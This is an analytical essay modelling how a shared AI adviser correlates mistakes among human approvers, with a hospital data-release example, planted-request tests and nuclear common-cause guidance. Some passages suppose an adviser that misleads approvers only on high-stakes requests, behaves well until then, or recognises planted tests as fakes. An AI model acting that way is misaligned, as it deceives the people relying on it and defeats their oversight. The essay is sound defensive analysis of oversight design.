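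The damage from wrong advice grows with the size of the group. In this example, right advice raises one person's accuracy by 15 points and wrong advice lowers it by 35. For a majority vote of eleven people, right advice adds about 8 points, because the group was usually right already, and wrong advice takes away 77. *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* (2022) reaches the same conclusion with a theoretical model and numerical experiments, and recommends withholding more advice from larger crowds. In an experiment in which people classified images, adjusting the advice to the size of the crowd reduced the harm from wrong advice and made the crowd more accurate.

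Something similar happens when a group averages estimates. If ten people each take the midpoint between their own estimate and the AI's, the AI's estimate makes up half of the group's average, and each person's makes up a twentieth. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* describes a correction that requires recording each person's estimate before and after they see the AI's. It moves the final average towards the average of the first estimates if people gave the AI too much weight, and away from it if they gave the AI too little. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected average was at least as accurate as the AI-assisted crowd, the AI alone and the unassisted crowd.

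### What happens when everyone must agree

Fügener and colleagues studied groups that pool their answers rather than groups that use an approval rule. Berger and colleagues' averages allow a rough calculation for a rule under which a mistake goes through only if everyone makes it. Before seeing any advice, people were wrong on about 27% of the cases the AI got right and 43% of those it got wrong. If they then changed their answers at the rates given earlier, 34% towards right advice and 20% towards wrong advice, they would be wrong on 18% and 55% of those cases. The next table is based on the assumption that people's errors are independent of each other within the cases the AI got right, and likewise within those it got wrong.

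| People who must all be wrong | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 26% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Advice from a shared AI noticeably lowers the chance that one approver is wrong, and slightly lowers the chance that two approvers are both wrong. With three approvers, it raises the chance that all of them are wrong, and with five it more than doubles that chance. The advice prevents many mistakes that individuals make separately, which a group of approvers would have caught anyway, but it adds a smaller number of mistakes that they all make together.

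The exact crossing point is uncertain. Berger and colleagues' direct comparison of accuracy implies a smaller effect, with a gain of about 5.5 points when the AI is right and a loss of about 5.3 when it is wrong. With those figures, three people do equally well with or without the adviser, and five do about 40% worse with it. The true figures in both columns would be higher because some cases are hard for everybody. A much more accurate adviser would do better, unless somebody were using it to mislead.

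Not every experiment finds that AI advice makes people's judgments more alike. In *Ai-augmented Predictions*, people who forecast events with the help of language models were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. The study found no consistent evidence that the assistants made forecasts less diverse and so weakened the crowd's combined forecast.

The control group in that study also had an AI model, though a weaker one that did not give specific forecasts, so the study does not show whether people without AI would have made more diverse forecasts. Forecasters who each talk with an assistant may also get more varied advice than people who all see the same label on the same image.

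### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Participants in experiments are asked to use an AI, but outside the laboratory people may ignore it. Spiro looked for AI's influence on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's forecast before that month with its forecast after the start of February 2023. If forecasters had begun to rely on AI, the community's forecast should have moved towards the answer that language models give.

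The community's forecasts did move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasts also tend to move towards the truth as news arrives, and the models' answers were often close to the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the actual outcome, the coefficient for the AI was 0.023, with a p-value of 0.36, so the remaining effect could easily have been chance. A coefficient of that size means that if the models' answer was 20 percentage points above the community's earlier forecast, the community moved about half a point towards it.

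This result is only weak evidence that there was no influence. The test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, and Spiro estimates that a proper test would have needed about 500 questions. The confidence interval for the coefficient runs from −0.027 to 0.073. Its upper end is larger than the coefficient for the actual outcome, 0.061, so the data are compatible with an AI influence as strong as that of the outcome over those months.

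The AI forecasts also came from models available in 2025, such as GPT-4o, whereas someone who consulted ChatGPT in early 2023 would have used an older model. If the older model gave different answers, the comparison would miss some of its influence. In February 2023, ChatGPT had also been out for only about two months, so many forecasters may not yet have tried it.

Metaculus forecasters are also unusually hard to mislead. On Spiro's questions, the community had a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast, where zero is perfect) of 0.084, while the best model scored 0.161. The forecasters therefore had good reason to ignore the models. Metaculus also combines forecasts by taking their median, which barely moves if a minority copies an AI. The variance of the community's forecasts did not change either, but that variance is measured across questions, so it doesn't show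 whether individual forecasters agreed with each other more.

In another test, Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and compared the models' average bias on each with the community's. For questions that closed before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar (correlation 0.87). For example, both overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points. For questions that closed later, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if the models were spreading their biases. But with five subjects, and only six later questions about health, the drop is little more than noise, and it was not statistically significant.

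Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, so they may reinforce mistakes that people already make. If so, an approver who consults a model finds support for a mistake that a colleague might have challenged.

### Panels that judge the same case

Several professions use something like k-of-n approval. Two radiologists may read the same mammogram, several referees may judge the same paper, and a software company may require two engineers to approve a change. If everyone on such a panel began to use the same AI system, a researcher could compare how often they made the same mistake before and after.

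The medical data in Berger and colleagues' collection come close to this. In one study, ten doctors with at least five years' experience of colonoscopy and eleven less experienced doctors each judged the same 504 cases, with and without AI. Two other studies covered skin lesions. In the larger one, which involved expert dermatologists, keeping the human and AI judgments separate improved accuracy by 3 points, but explaining the AI's advice gave no improvement over the advice alone.

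Berger and colleagues used these records to compare accuracy, which doesn't show whether two doctors missed the same lesions. The records should allow that calculation, since each doctor judged the same cases. It would involve counting how often both doctors in each pair were wrong with and without the AI, then comparing any increase with the change in individual error rates. A rise in joint misses among cases where the AI was wrong would be the clearest sign that the shared adviser led doctors to make the same mistakes.

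The closest match to an approval decision is an experiment in which people reviewed innovation proposals. According to APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a repost of a Computerworld article, reviewers followed the AI both when it approved ideas that independent experts had found poor and when it rejected promising ones. They deferred to wrong decisions more often when the AI explained its decisions, which conflicts with the hope that an explanation gives an approver something to check. This summary is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the published experiments. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern when they compared people who received explanations with people who received only the AI's answer.

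These reviewers could wrongly approve a poor proposal. The summary doesn't report whether two reviewers of the same poor proposal both approved it more often than their individual error rates would predict.

None of these experiments had several people vote on the same request under a k-of-n rule while sharing an adviser. Tsuchiya and Baba studied people deciding alone, Berger and colleagues recombined individual answers, and Fügener and colleagues simulated their groups. Applying the results to approvers assumes that people who give way to wrong advice alone will also do so when they know that others are voting. Knowing that a colleague will also check might make each approver less careful, but approvers can also warn each other, which the participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment could not do. A direct test would give the same bad requests to teams with a shared adviser, teams with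 separate advisers and teams with none, and count how many each team let through.

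## Can a shared adviser make approvals safer?

A shared adviser does harm when it is wrong, but it may be right far more often. At the hospital, the assistant might read all sixty pages, find the list of columns on page 41 and warn all three approvers that birth dates and postcodes can identify patients. All three would then refuse, and it would not matter that their reason came from a single source.

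Good advice can greatly reduce wrongful approvals. Suppose sound advice cuts each approver's chance of a wrongful approval from 0.1 to 0.02, a much bigger improvement than most experiments on AI advice have found. If the approvers' remaining failures are independent, three of them would let through 8 bad requests in a million instead of 1,000. Without advice, five approvers would do about as well.

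Advice may also reduce wrongful refusals. If it cut each approver's refusals of good requests from one in ten to one in fifty, three approvers would block 6% of good requests instead of 27%.

Advice can make approvers' errors more correlated and still make approvals safer. If two unaided approvers each miss 10% of bad requests independently, both miss 10 in 1,000. If advice cuts each approver's miss rate to 2% but raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.3, both miss only about 6 in 1,000. An auditor who tracked only the correlation would think approvals had become less safe, because correlation measures how similar the approvers' results are, not how often they are wrong.

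### Condorcet's jury theorem

Political theorists have long debated whether people who share an influence can still decide well as a group. The debate starts from Condorcet's theorem, which Sasahara and colleagues applied to panels of AI advisers. The theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where each member independently has the same probability r, above one half, of picking the right one. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches 1 (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). With r = 0.7, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%.

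The theorem works for the same reason that many tosses of a coin will show whether it is biased. In a large group whose members judge independently, the share who are right will be close to r, and since r is above one half, they will almost certainly form a majority. If all members always gave the same answer, the group would be right 70% of the time, whatever its size.

Voters may not be independent even if they never communicate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who vote in secret still share evidence, concepts and even room temperature. If one of them is right, these shared conditions were probably helpful, so the others are more likely to be right too.

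The usual remedy is to assume that voters are independent only once their shared influences are fixed. For approvers, this means considering pushed requests separately from the rest. Failures can be independent within each group even when they are correlated across all requests, as in the earlier calculation with s = 0.55.

Conditioning on the shared source repairs the independence assumption but undermines the assumption that people are usually right. On requests where the source misleads them, they may be wrong more often than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension and describes a version of Condorcet's jury theorem that allows for it. In that version, majorities still become more accurate as the group grows, provided that helpful conditions are more common than equally unhelpful ones, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 1. The limit is the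 probability that the shared conditions favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

### Jurors who see the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out this limit for a jury. If you knew a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted "not guilty", you would infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Under Condorcet's assumption, you could infer nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

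In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. But even an ideal observer can be wrong, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal interpretation, so its chance of being correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

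Suppose the evidence points to the truth 95% of the time and each juror interprets it ideally 80% of the time. One juror is then right 77% of the time and a majority of eleven 94%, but no jury can get above 95%. If jurors with the same individual accuracy were independent, a majority of eleven would be right almost 98% of the time, and a larger jury would do better.

Unanimity doesn't remove this limit. If the defendant was equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the trial, a unanimous guilty verdict from a huge jury makes guilt 95% likely. A court that required a probability above 95% could never convict, even if ten million jurors agreed.

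Approvers who read only the adviser's briefing are in the same position, with the briefing as their evidence. Whether the briefing helps them depends on what they would have read without it, because unaided approvers have a limit too. The adviser raises that limit if it reports what is on page 41 of the application when no approver would have read that far, and lowers it if it leaves that page out when at least one approver would have read it.

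The limit also applies only to majority voting. If everyone must consent, a large enough group of approvers will block almost any misleading request, but it will also block good ones. Eleven approvers who each interpret the evidence ideally 80% of the time would all say yes to a good request with sound evidence only 9% of the time.

### Following a leader

An adviser can also influence people who have evidence of their own. In *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) model voters who each copy an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise vote independently. The leader is exactly as competent as the voters, so copying leaves each voter's accuracy unchanged and only makes the votes more alike.

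Suppose that voters and leader are each right 70% of the time and π = 0.5. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right only 35% of the time, so a very large group nearly always repeats the leader's mistake and its accuracy falls to the leader's 70%. With π = 0.2, each voter is still right 56% of the time when the leader is wrong, so a large enough group will nearly always overrule the leader. Large groups stop correcting the leader's mistakes once π exceeds about 0.29, where (1 − π) × 0.7 = 0.5.

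Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, proved a much more general version. Voters may differ in competence, some may be malicious, and there may be more than two options. Let Δ be the margin by which the average voter, left alone, is more likely to support the right option than any particular wrong one. A large enough group will then almost certainly find the right answer, even if the leader is always wrong, as long as

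π < Δ / (1 + Δ)

In the example, Δ = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which again gives 0.29.

People may well copy an AI more often than this threshold. It is roughly 22% for Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, who were right about 64% of the time on their own, but they abandoned at least 27% of their correct answers when a single AI gave a wrong one.

Even below the threshold, the group has to be large. With Δ = 0.4, π = 0.2 and a leader who is always wrong, Karge and colleagues' formula guarantees 90% accuracy only with 320 voters. The formula is cautious, but a simple two-option vote would still need over a hundred voters, and a typical approval team has three to five members.

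*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that large groups can also find the truth if the average covariance between voters (the correlation before scaling) becomes small as the group grows. That could happen in a society with many separate sources of advice, but if everyone consults one adviser to the same degree, adding people doesn't reduce the average covariance.

### Can following a leader help?

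These results don't rule out a benefit from good leaders. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that under certain conditions deference can make individuals, and therefore the group, more competent without violating independence. This is easiest to see when each voter has a different leader. Suppose three people who are each right 70% of the time follow separate leaders half the time, and each leader is independently right 90% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises to 80%, their errors remain independent, and their majority is right about 90% of the time instead of 78%.

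With one shared leader of the same quality, the majority of three is right 87% of the time. That is worse than with separate leaders but much better than with none. With eleven people, the shared leader lowers the majority's accuracy from 92% to 91%.

Cato and Inoue (2023), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, conclude, paradoxically, that good leaders may be bad for a group and bad leaders good, because the theorem can fail when a leader's opinions are reliable. This could happen because people have good reason to defer to a reliable leader. If someone who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a leader who is right 90% of the time, the leader is right in 79% of such cases, so it makes sense to adopt the leader's view. If everyone does so, the group is right 90% of the time, whatever its size. If the leader were right only 60% of the time, everyone would sensibly ignore the leader, and the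 group's accuracy would approach 100% as it grew.

Suppose a leader is right 90% of the time and each member of a group is right 70% of the time. Under majority voting, members who vote independently need a group of nine to match the leader, so smaller groups do better by copying the leader. If approval requires everyone's consent, that advantage disappears with only two approvers. Two approvers who each independently approve 30% of bad requests will both approve 9% of them, while two who always copy the leader will both approve 10%.

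*First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation* (Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) applies the opinion-leader model to a panel of people advised by one AI system. Each person forms a view, sees the AI's answer, and either copies it or keeps their own. In one example, 50 people choose between three answers, and the AI is right only 20% of the time. If each person copies the AI one time in ten, the panel's guaranteed accuracy is 16%, compared with 79% without the AI by the same formula.

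This is weak evidence that advice does harm, because the guaranteed accuracy in the same example falls to 68% even if the AI is always right. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the leader endorses the wrong answers along with the right one. In reality, copying an AI that is always right and gives one answer could only help. Karge, Ferguson and colleagues leave to future work the question of when AI influence is beneficial.

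### How often can the adviser mislead?

We can estimate those conditions with a simple model. Let m be the probability that the adviser pushes for approval of a bad request. When it does, each approver approves the request with probability s = 0.55. Otherwise the adviser is sound, and each approver's chance of a wrongful approval falls from 0.1 to 0.02. We assume that all n approvers must consent and that their failures are independent given whether the adviser is sound or pushing.

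1. Without advice, they all fail with probability 0.1ⁿ.
2. With advice, they all fail with probability (1 − m) × 0.02ⁿ + m × 0.55ⁿ.
3. Advice lowers the risk if the second figure is smaller than the first. Collecting the terms in m gives m × (0.55ⁿ − 0.02ⁿ) < 0.1ⁿ − 0.02ⁿ.
4. Dividing gives the break-even point:

m = (0.1ⁿ − 0.02ⁿ) / (0.55ⁿ − 0.02ⁿ)

For one approver, the break-even point is 0.08/0.53, or about 15%, so an adviser could mislead on one bad request in seven and still do more good than harm. The break-even point is 3.2% for two approvers and 0.6% for three. Each further approver divides it by about 5.5, so with five approvers, the adviser must mislead on fewer than one bad request in 5,000.

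The break-even point falls because a team catches most individual mistakes without advice, as in the earlier calculation from Berger and colleagues' data. With three approvers, sound advice can prevent at most one joint failure per 1,000 bad requests, while a push causes about 166. Improving the sound advice therefore hardly changes the result. Even if it eliminated wrongful approvals, m would still have to be below 0.6% with three approvers.

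The model makes the adviser look worse than it should in one respect, because it assumes that unaided approvers fail independently. They probably find some of the same requests hard. The next table compares the independent case with the beta-binomial model, using a correlation of 0.2 between approvers without advice, with sound advice and under a push.

| Approvers, all of whom must consent | Break-even m if independent | Break-even m if ρ = 0.2 |
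|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 1.9% |

The more the approvers' own mistakes overlap, the less protection a shared adviser can take away. But if a push convinces either all of the approvers or none, and their failures are otherwise independent, the break-even point for three approvers drops to 0.18%.

The model may overstate how much more readily approvers follow good advice than bad. Suppose instead that they copy the adviser with a fixed probability and otherwise decide alone. To cut their failure rate from 0.1 to 0.02, they must copy it 80% of the time. A push then succeeds with each approver 82% of the time, not 55%. The break-even points become 10% for one approver, 1.4% for two and 0.18% for three. Berger and colleagues' participants did switch somewhat more readily towards right advice than wrong advice. Approvers can safely use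 more advice if they are better at telling good advice from bad.

### Advising only some of the approvers

An organisation can give the adviser to some approvers and not others. Suppose two of three approvers use it, and the third works unaided and fails independently of them. Her failure probability of 0.1 multiplies the risk whether or not the other two are advised, so the break-even point is 3.2%, the same as for two approvers. The next table shows how many bad requests in a million get past all three approvers under the original assumptions.

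| m | None advised | One advised | Two advised | All three advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 201 | 43 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 205 | 70 | 174 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 253 | 342 | 1,672 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 465 | 1,551 | 8,326 |

Advising all three approvers is best only if the adviser almost never misleads. Advising one is never the worst choice here, and it halves the risk even if the adviser pushes on one bad request in twenty. This is a good reason to keep some approvers unaided when nobody knows m. But if the unaided approvers read a summary that the adviser prepared, the figures for three advised approvers apply.

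### Refused requests and rare, costly ones

The break-even point accounts only for wrongful approvals, but wrongful refusals also do harm. Suppose an organisation receives a million requests, of which 10,000 are bad, and m is 5%, far above the break-even point for three approvers. About 10 bad requests go ahead without advice, and about 83 with it. But if advice cuts each approver's wrongful refusals from 10% to 2%, the team refuses about 210,000 fewer good requests. Advice is then worthwhile unless a wrongful approval does more than about 2,900 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Wrongly approving an expense claim probably doesn't do that much harm, but wrongly approving the deletion of a bank's only backup might do far more, especially as nobody can undo the deletion, while a requester can appeal against a refusal.

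The average m can also obscure which requests the adviser misleads approvers on. Suppose one bad request in 1,000 is high-stakes, and the adviser misleads approvers on all of those and no others. Then m is 0.1%, well below the break-even point for three approvers. Out of a million bad requests, advice cuts the number that go ahead from 1,000 to about 174. But 166 of those are high-stakes, compared with one without advice. If a high-stakes mistake does more than about six times as much harm as an ordinary one, the advice increases total harm.

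A good record therefore gives limited reassurance. If an organisation checked 500 bad requests and found that the adviser had pushed on none of them, it could be about 95% confident that m was below 0.6%, as long as future requests resembled those. An adviser that behaves well until a high-stakes request would pass the same check, and so would one that someone could tamper with later.

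## How can an organisation find out how many independent approvals it has?

An organisation can start without any statistics, by writing down where each approver's information comes from. Suppose the hospital now has five approvers and releases a patient file when any three of them consent (k = 3). Their sources might look like this:

| Approver | AI assistant | Briefing | Records opened | Screen used to vote |
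|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy lawyer | Legal product built on model X | Automatic summary, written by model X | The company's application | Approval portal |
| Head of research | Chatbot running model X | Automatic summary | The company's application | Approval portal |
| Security manager | Monitoring assistant built on model Y | Automatic summary | Server logs | Approval portal |
| Patient representative | None | Phone call from the research office, which reads out the summary | None | Approval portal |
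| Database manager | None | None | The patient file itself | Approval portal |

Model X is behind two approvers' assistants, and model Y is behind a third's. Model X also writes the summary, which the security manager reads and the patient representative hears over the phone. An auditor who looked only at the assistants would find no model that reaches three people, so the scheme would seem to pass.

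The problem is easier to see if the hospital sorts the same information by source:

| Source | Approvers it could mislead together |
|---|---|
| Approval portal | All five |
| Model X | Lawyer, head of research, security manager, patient representative |
| The company's application | The same four, two of them through the summary |
| Model Y | Security manager |
| Database software | Database manager |

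If any one of these sets contains k or more people, a single source can supply every approval the rule requires. At this hospital, the portal, model X and the application could each do so.

The hospital should fill in the table from what approvers opened for the last few requests, because their general descriptions of how they work may leave out a phone call. It should also list anyone who can edit the summariser's instructions.

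### Sets that may fail together

Computer scientists use the same kind of list to design services that keep copies of data on several servers and should keep giving correct answers even if an attacker takes over some of them. Designers often assume that at most a certain number of servers will fail. In their 1997 conference paper *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, Malkhi and Reiter point out that this can be a poor assumption, because an attacker who breaks into one server may find it easier to break into others that are nearby, have the same administrators or run the same software.

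"Byzantine Quorum Systems" starts from a list of sets of servers, called a fail-prone system, and assumes that at any time all the faulty servers belong to one of the sets. A limit of f faulty servers is a special case, where the list contains every possible set of f servers. In one of the paper's examples, the servers form local clusters and at most one cluster is faulty at a time, so the design treats each cluster as a single server. Counted this way, the hospital's five approvers amount to two, the database manager and everybody else, or to one while they all vote through the same portal.

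Malkhi and Reiter also require that no set on the list can stop the whole service. For approvals, the equivalent test is whether enough approvers would remain if the hospital learned that a source was wrong and disregarded everyone who relied on it. If it stopped trusting model X today, only the database manager would remain, so no file could go out. That would be tolerable for research data but not for restoring a backup during an emergency.

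So k has to be larger than the biggest set, and at least k people have to remain when that set is removed. With five approvers and k = 3, no set can contain more than two people. (The conditions for servers are stricter, because users must also be able to tell current data from false or outdated copies. A service needs at least five servers to withstand one bad one, whereas three approvers with k = 2 can withstand one bad approver.)

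The hospital could meet both conditions with two changes:

1. The lawyer and the patient representative stop using the summary and anything built on model X. They read the application beside a list of the file's columns, which a simple program generates from the file.
2. Before the release, every approver checks the file's number and columns on a second screen that the portal does not control.

Model X now reaches only the head of research and the security manager, and the column program reaches only the lawyer and the patient representative. A faulty portal could no longer mislead everyone by itself, as long as people read the second screen. The signers at Bybit had a second screen but apparently did not check it fully.

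The new arrangement withstands one bad source at a time, but if model X and the column program were both wrong about the same file, together they could mislead four people. An organisation worried about two sources failing at once should combine the sets in pairs and repeat the test.

The hospital should be careful about who sees the list. Malkhi and Reiter warn that revealing the failures a system can withstand could guide an attacker by also revealing those it cannot. They suggest a design that doesn't give users the list, although they acknowledge that this might only obscure the weak points.

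The list's more basic limitation is that it records who could be misled together, not how often this happens. Approvers may ignore a source they share, or they may share nothing and still fail together, for example on the same difficult requests or because they use models from different companies that make the same mistakes. The hospital has to measure how often its approvers fail together to find out.

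### Planted requests

A planted request is a test request that should be refused. The organisation puts it through the normal approval process to see who approves it. For example, the hospital might submit an application for a file containing full birth dates and postcodes, after making sure that no file will go out even if everyone consents.

Every approver has to vote on every planted request. A system such as AWS's runs the operation as soon as enough people have approved, so some votes would be missing. The hospital would need to keep the test open until everyone has decided.

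For each pair of approvers, it then counts two things. Let w be the number of planted requests that the first approver wrongly approved, and m the number that both did. If p is the second approver's failure probability, the degree of dependence is

a = (m − wp) / (w(1 − p))

This is a rearrangement of the THERP formula, which Yang and Park used on their simulator records. The numerator is the number of joint failures in excess of wp, the number expected by coincidence. The denominator is the largest possible excess, which occurs when the second approver fails every time the first does.

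Suppose two approvers each wrongly approve 20 of 200 planted requests, so p = 0.1. If six of those requests are the same for both, then a = (6 − 2) / (20 × 0.9), or about 0.22. Yang and Park had to assume a value for p, but the hospital can use the second approver's failure rate across all the planted requests, provided each request is separate from the others.

### How many planted requests are enough?

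Two approvers who each fail on 10% of planted requests (p = 0.1) should both fail on about 2 requests out of 200 if their failures are independent, and on about 5.6 if the correlation between their failures is 0.2. The difference is only three or four requests, and each additional joint failure raises the estimated correlation by about 0.06. Six joint failures would be consistent with a correlation anywhere between about zero and 0.6.

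If the hospital treated five or more joint failures as evidence of dependence, it would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when the approvers were independent, and it would miss a correlation of 0.2 about a third of the time. Detecting that correlation 90% of the time, with the same false alarm rate, would take roughly 470 planted requests.

The number of independent approvals is even harder to estimate for larger groups. Among 200 planted requests, three approvers would all fail on about 2 under the beta-binomial model and 4 under the common-shock model. The hospital could not tell the models apart from so few cases, even though they predict very different risks for a larger team.

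Few organisations could run tests on this scale. A team that handles twenty requests a week would have to fake nearly one in five of them for a year to reach 200. Approvers would probably become more careful, or learn to recognise the fakes. The supplier might also change the model several times during the year, so the total would mix results from several advisers.

### Planting bad advice as well

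For some planted requests, the hospital can also plant the bad advice by replacing the usual summary with one that leaves out the postcodes and recommends approval. Approvers fail much more often on these requests, so the test needs fewer of them, and it gives an estimate of susceptibility, s.

With s = 0.55, an approver would wrongly approve about 22 of 40 such requests. From that result, the hospital could estimate that the true value of s is between about 0.40 and 0.69. If three approvers resist independently, the chance that all three wrongly approve a request is between 6% and 33%. Even 6% is far above the 0.1% that the hospital would expect from three independent approvers with p = 0.1. With that independence and s = 0.55, all three would wrongly approve about 6 or 7 of the 40 requests, and a much higher number would suggest that their resistance was not independent.

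This estimate probably understates how well a determined persuader would do. The hospital's fake summary is the same for everyone and does not answer questions, but a real attacker could tailor the arguments to each person and try again. The estimate also doesn't measure how often the adviser misleads people in practice.

Faking summaries also harms morale, and approvers who find out may stop trusting accurate summaries. Warning them that some summaries will be wrong is fairer and may make them read the originals more often, but the test would then measure how they behave when they are on their guard.

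### What testing cannot find

Neither kind of test can detect an adviser that misleads only on the request an attacker cares about, so even a perfect result gives limited reassurance. An adviser that had acquired a harmful goal in training might also recognise a planted request as a fake.

Nuclear regulators have had a related argument with plant operators. When one of several duplicate machines fails, operators often test the others and, if they work, cite this as evidence that the cause was not shared. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2018, rejects this reasoning on the principle that showing the duplicates still work does not eliminate or reduce the potential for a common-cause failure. It also says that operators have spent considerable resources comparing individual parts, when the cause may lie in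 how the organisation runs its maintenance. The NRC admits that its treatment can make the calculated risk too high or too low, and presents the principle as a procedural decision until better methods exist.

### Assuming that the shared fault has happened

For digital safety systems, the NRC goes further and asks plants to assume that the shared fault exists. An unusual event in the reactor may trigger a hidden defect in every computer that runs the same software. The NRC's staff guidance for reviewing such systems, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), explains that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are. Engineers can still work out what would happen if one occurred.

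The guidance rests on a four-point policy:

1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough different layers of protection to cope with faults shared by its digital systems.
2. It analyses each assumed fault, using realistic assumptions about the plant, an assessment of risk, or both.
3. It shows that the fault can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is not significant to risk. If it cannot show this, "a diverse means must be provided".
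4. The control room has displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions that are independent of the digital system, unless a different approach is equally safe.

A diverse means is another way to do the job that is unlikely to suffer from the same fault. It can be automatic or manual, and it can perform a different function as long as the plant stays safe. It may also be ordinary equipment of good enough quality. For example, a plant may rely on an existing separate system to shut down the reactor if the applicant shows that the same fault would not disable it.

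Earlier policy gave plants less choice. Under the 1993 wording, a diverse means "shall be required" if a shared fault could disable a safety function. The present policy, which the NRC approved in May 2023, lets an applicant argue from risk that a diverse means is unnecessary. The wording may change again. In March 2026 the NRC released draft volumes of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026). In July it proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing under a presidential order to revise its regulations and guidance, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

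A plant can use testing to avoid having to assume the fault, but only if the system is simple enough to test completely. The tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program, on a system that accurately represents the one the plant will install. Nobody could test an AI assistant this way, since an approver can type anything into it.

The hospital can apply the same reasoning to the most harmful request it might receive. It assumes that model X steers everyone who relies on it towards approving a file that identifies every patient, and that they all approve it. Then it asks what would still stop the release or limit the damage. Instead of adding another approver, the hospital could use a simple program to block any file that contains both full birth dates and postcodes. It could also let researchers analyse the data on the hospital's computers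 without taking a copy away, so that it could end their access after a mistake.

This exercise doesn't require an estimate of a or s, or of how often the adviser misleads. But it can take a lot of work, because one can imagine a shared fault behind almost any safeguard. The NRC matches the depth of the analysis to the risk, and the hospital could similarly reserve the exercise for releases it cannot reverse.

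### The value of one unaided approver

An unaided approver decides without AI advice, using records that the shared adviser did not prepare. This approver is the closest equivalent to the manual controls in a reactor's control room.

When all three required approvers use the adviser and s = 0.55, a pushed request goes ahead with probability 0.166, as calculated earlier. If one of them works without the adviser and wrongly approves with probability p = 0.1, the probability falls to 0.55² × 0.1, or 0.030, which is 5.5 times lower. To get the risk that low by adding advised approvers, the hospital would need six of them rather than three.

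An unaided approver helps even more when the advised approvers tend to give way together. In the earlier example of a push that is strong half the time and weak the rest, three advised approvers let through 37% of pushed requests, while two advised and one unaided let through about 4%. If a push convinces either all the advised approvers or none of them, the figures are 55% and 5.5%.

The database manager's refusal must also be able to stop the request. Under the hospital's original three-of-five rule, if she decides unaided and the other four approvers are advised, a pushed request goes ahead 43% of the time, because those four can supply three approvals without her. If hers must be one of the three approvals, the figure falls to 7.6%.

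A compulsory approver can hold up every request when she is away. The hospital could train a second unaided person, but should not let a requester try both. If either can approve a request and they fail independently, trying both raises the chance of a wrongful approval from 10% to 19%. A rota that puts one of them on duty at a time avoids this, provided a refused request does not go to the other.

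### Keeping an approver unaided

The most important condition is that the adviser does not prepare what she reads. If it does, the risk returns to 0.166. If she relies on the automatic summary for only half of all requests, she still gives way about a third of the time on average, and the risk is about 0.10.

Avoiding the summary may not be enough, because an AI search tool may choose which records she sees, or the same model may have written the minutes of a meeting. Under a comparable NRC rule, digital systems that a plant counts as diverse may not share resources, such as power supplies or memory, whose failure could disable the safety function, or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. The hospital would have to ask where her documents came from, and ask again whenever it changes its software.

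She also needs the original file, and the time and skill to judge it. Similarly, the NRC accepts a manual action as a backup only if the applicant has shown that people can perform it reliably in the time available, using instruments that the same fault would not affect. The value p = 0.1 may be too low for requests that somebody has chosen because they are hard to judge. If she wrongly approves 30% of those, the combined risk is 0.09, which is three times the first estimate but still little more than half the risk with three advised approvers.

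Planted requests are much better for measuring the failure rate of one approver who doesn't use the AI adviser than for measuring how often two approvers fail together. If her true failure rate is 10%, 200 planted requests would produce about 20 failures, enough to place the rate between roughly 6% and 15%. Her result doesn't depend on how the adviser behaves during the test, but it does depend on whether the planted requests are as difficult as the real ones.

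Finally, the unaided approver should record her decision and reasons before she talks to the advised approvers, because they may pass on the adviser's argument when they reassure her. The hospital can then show her the AI's answer so that she can reconsider a request she was about to approve. But if the hospital lets her change a refusal to an approval after seeing the answer, she is no longer unaided on the requests where her refusal matters most.
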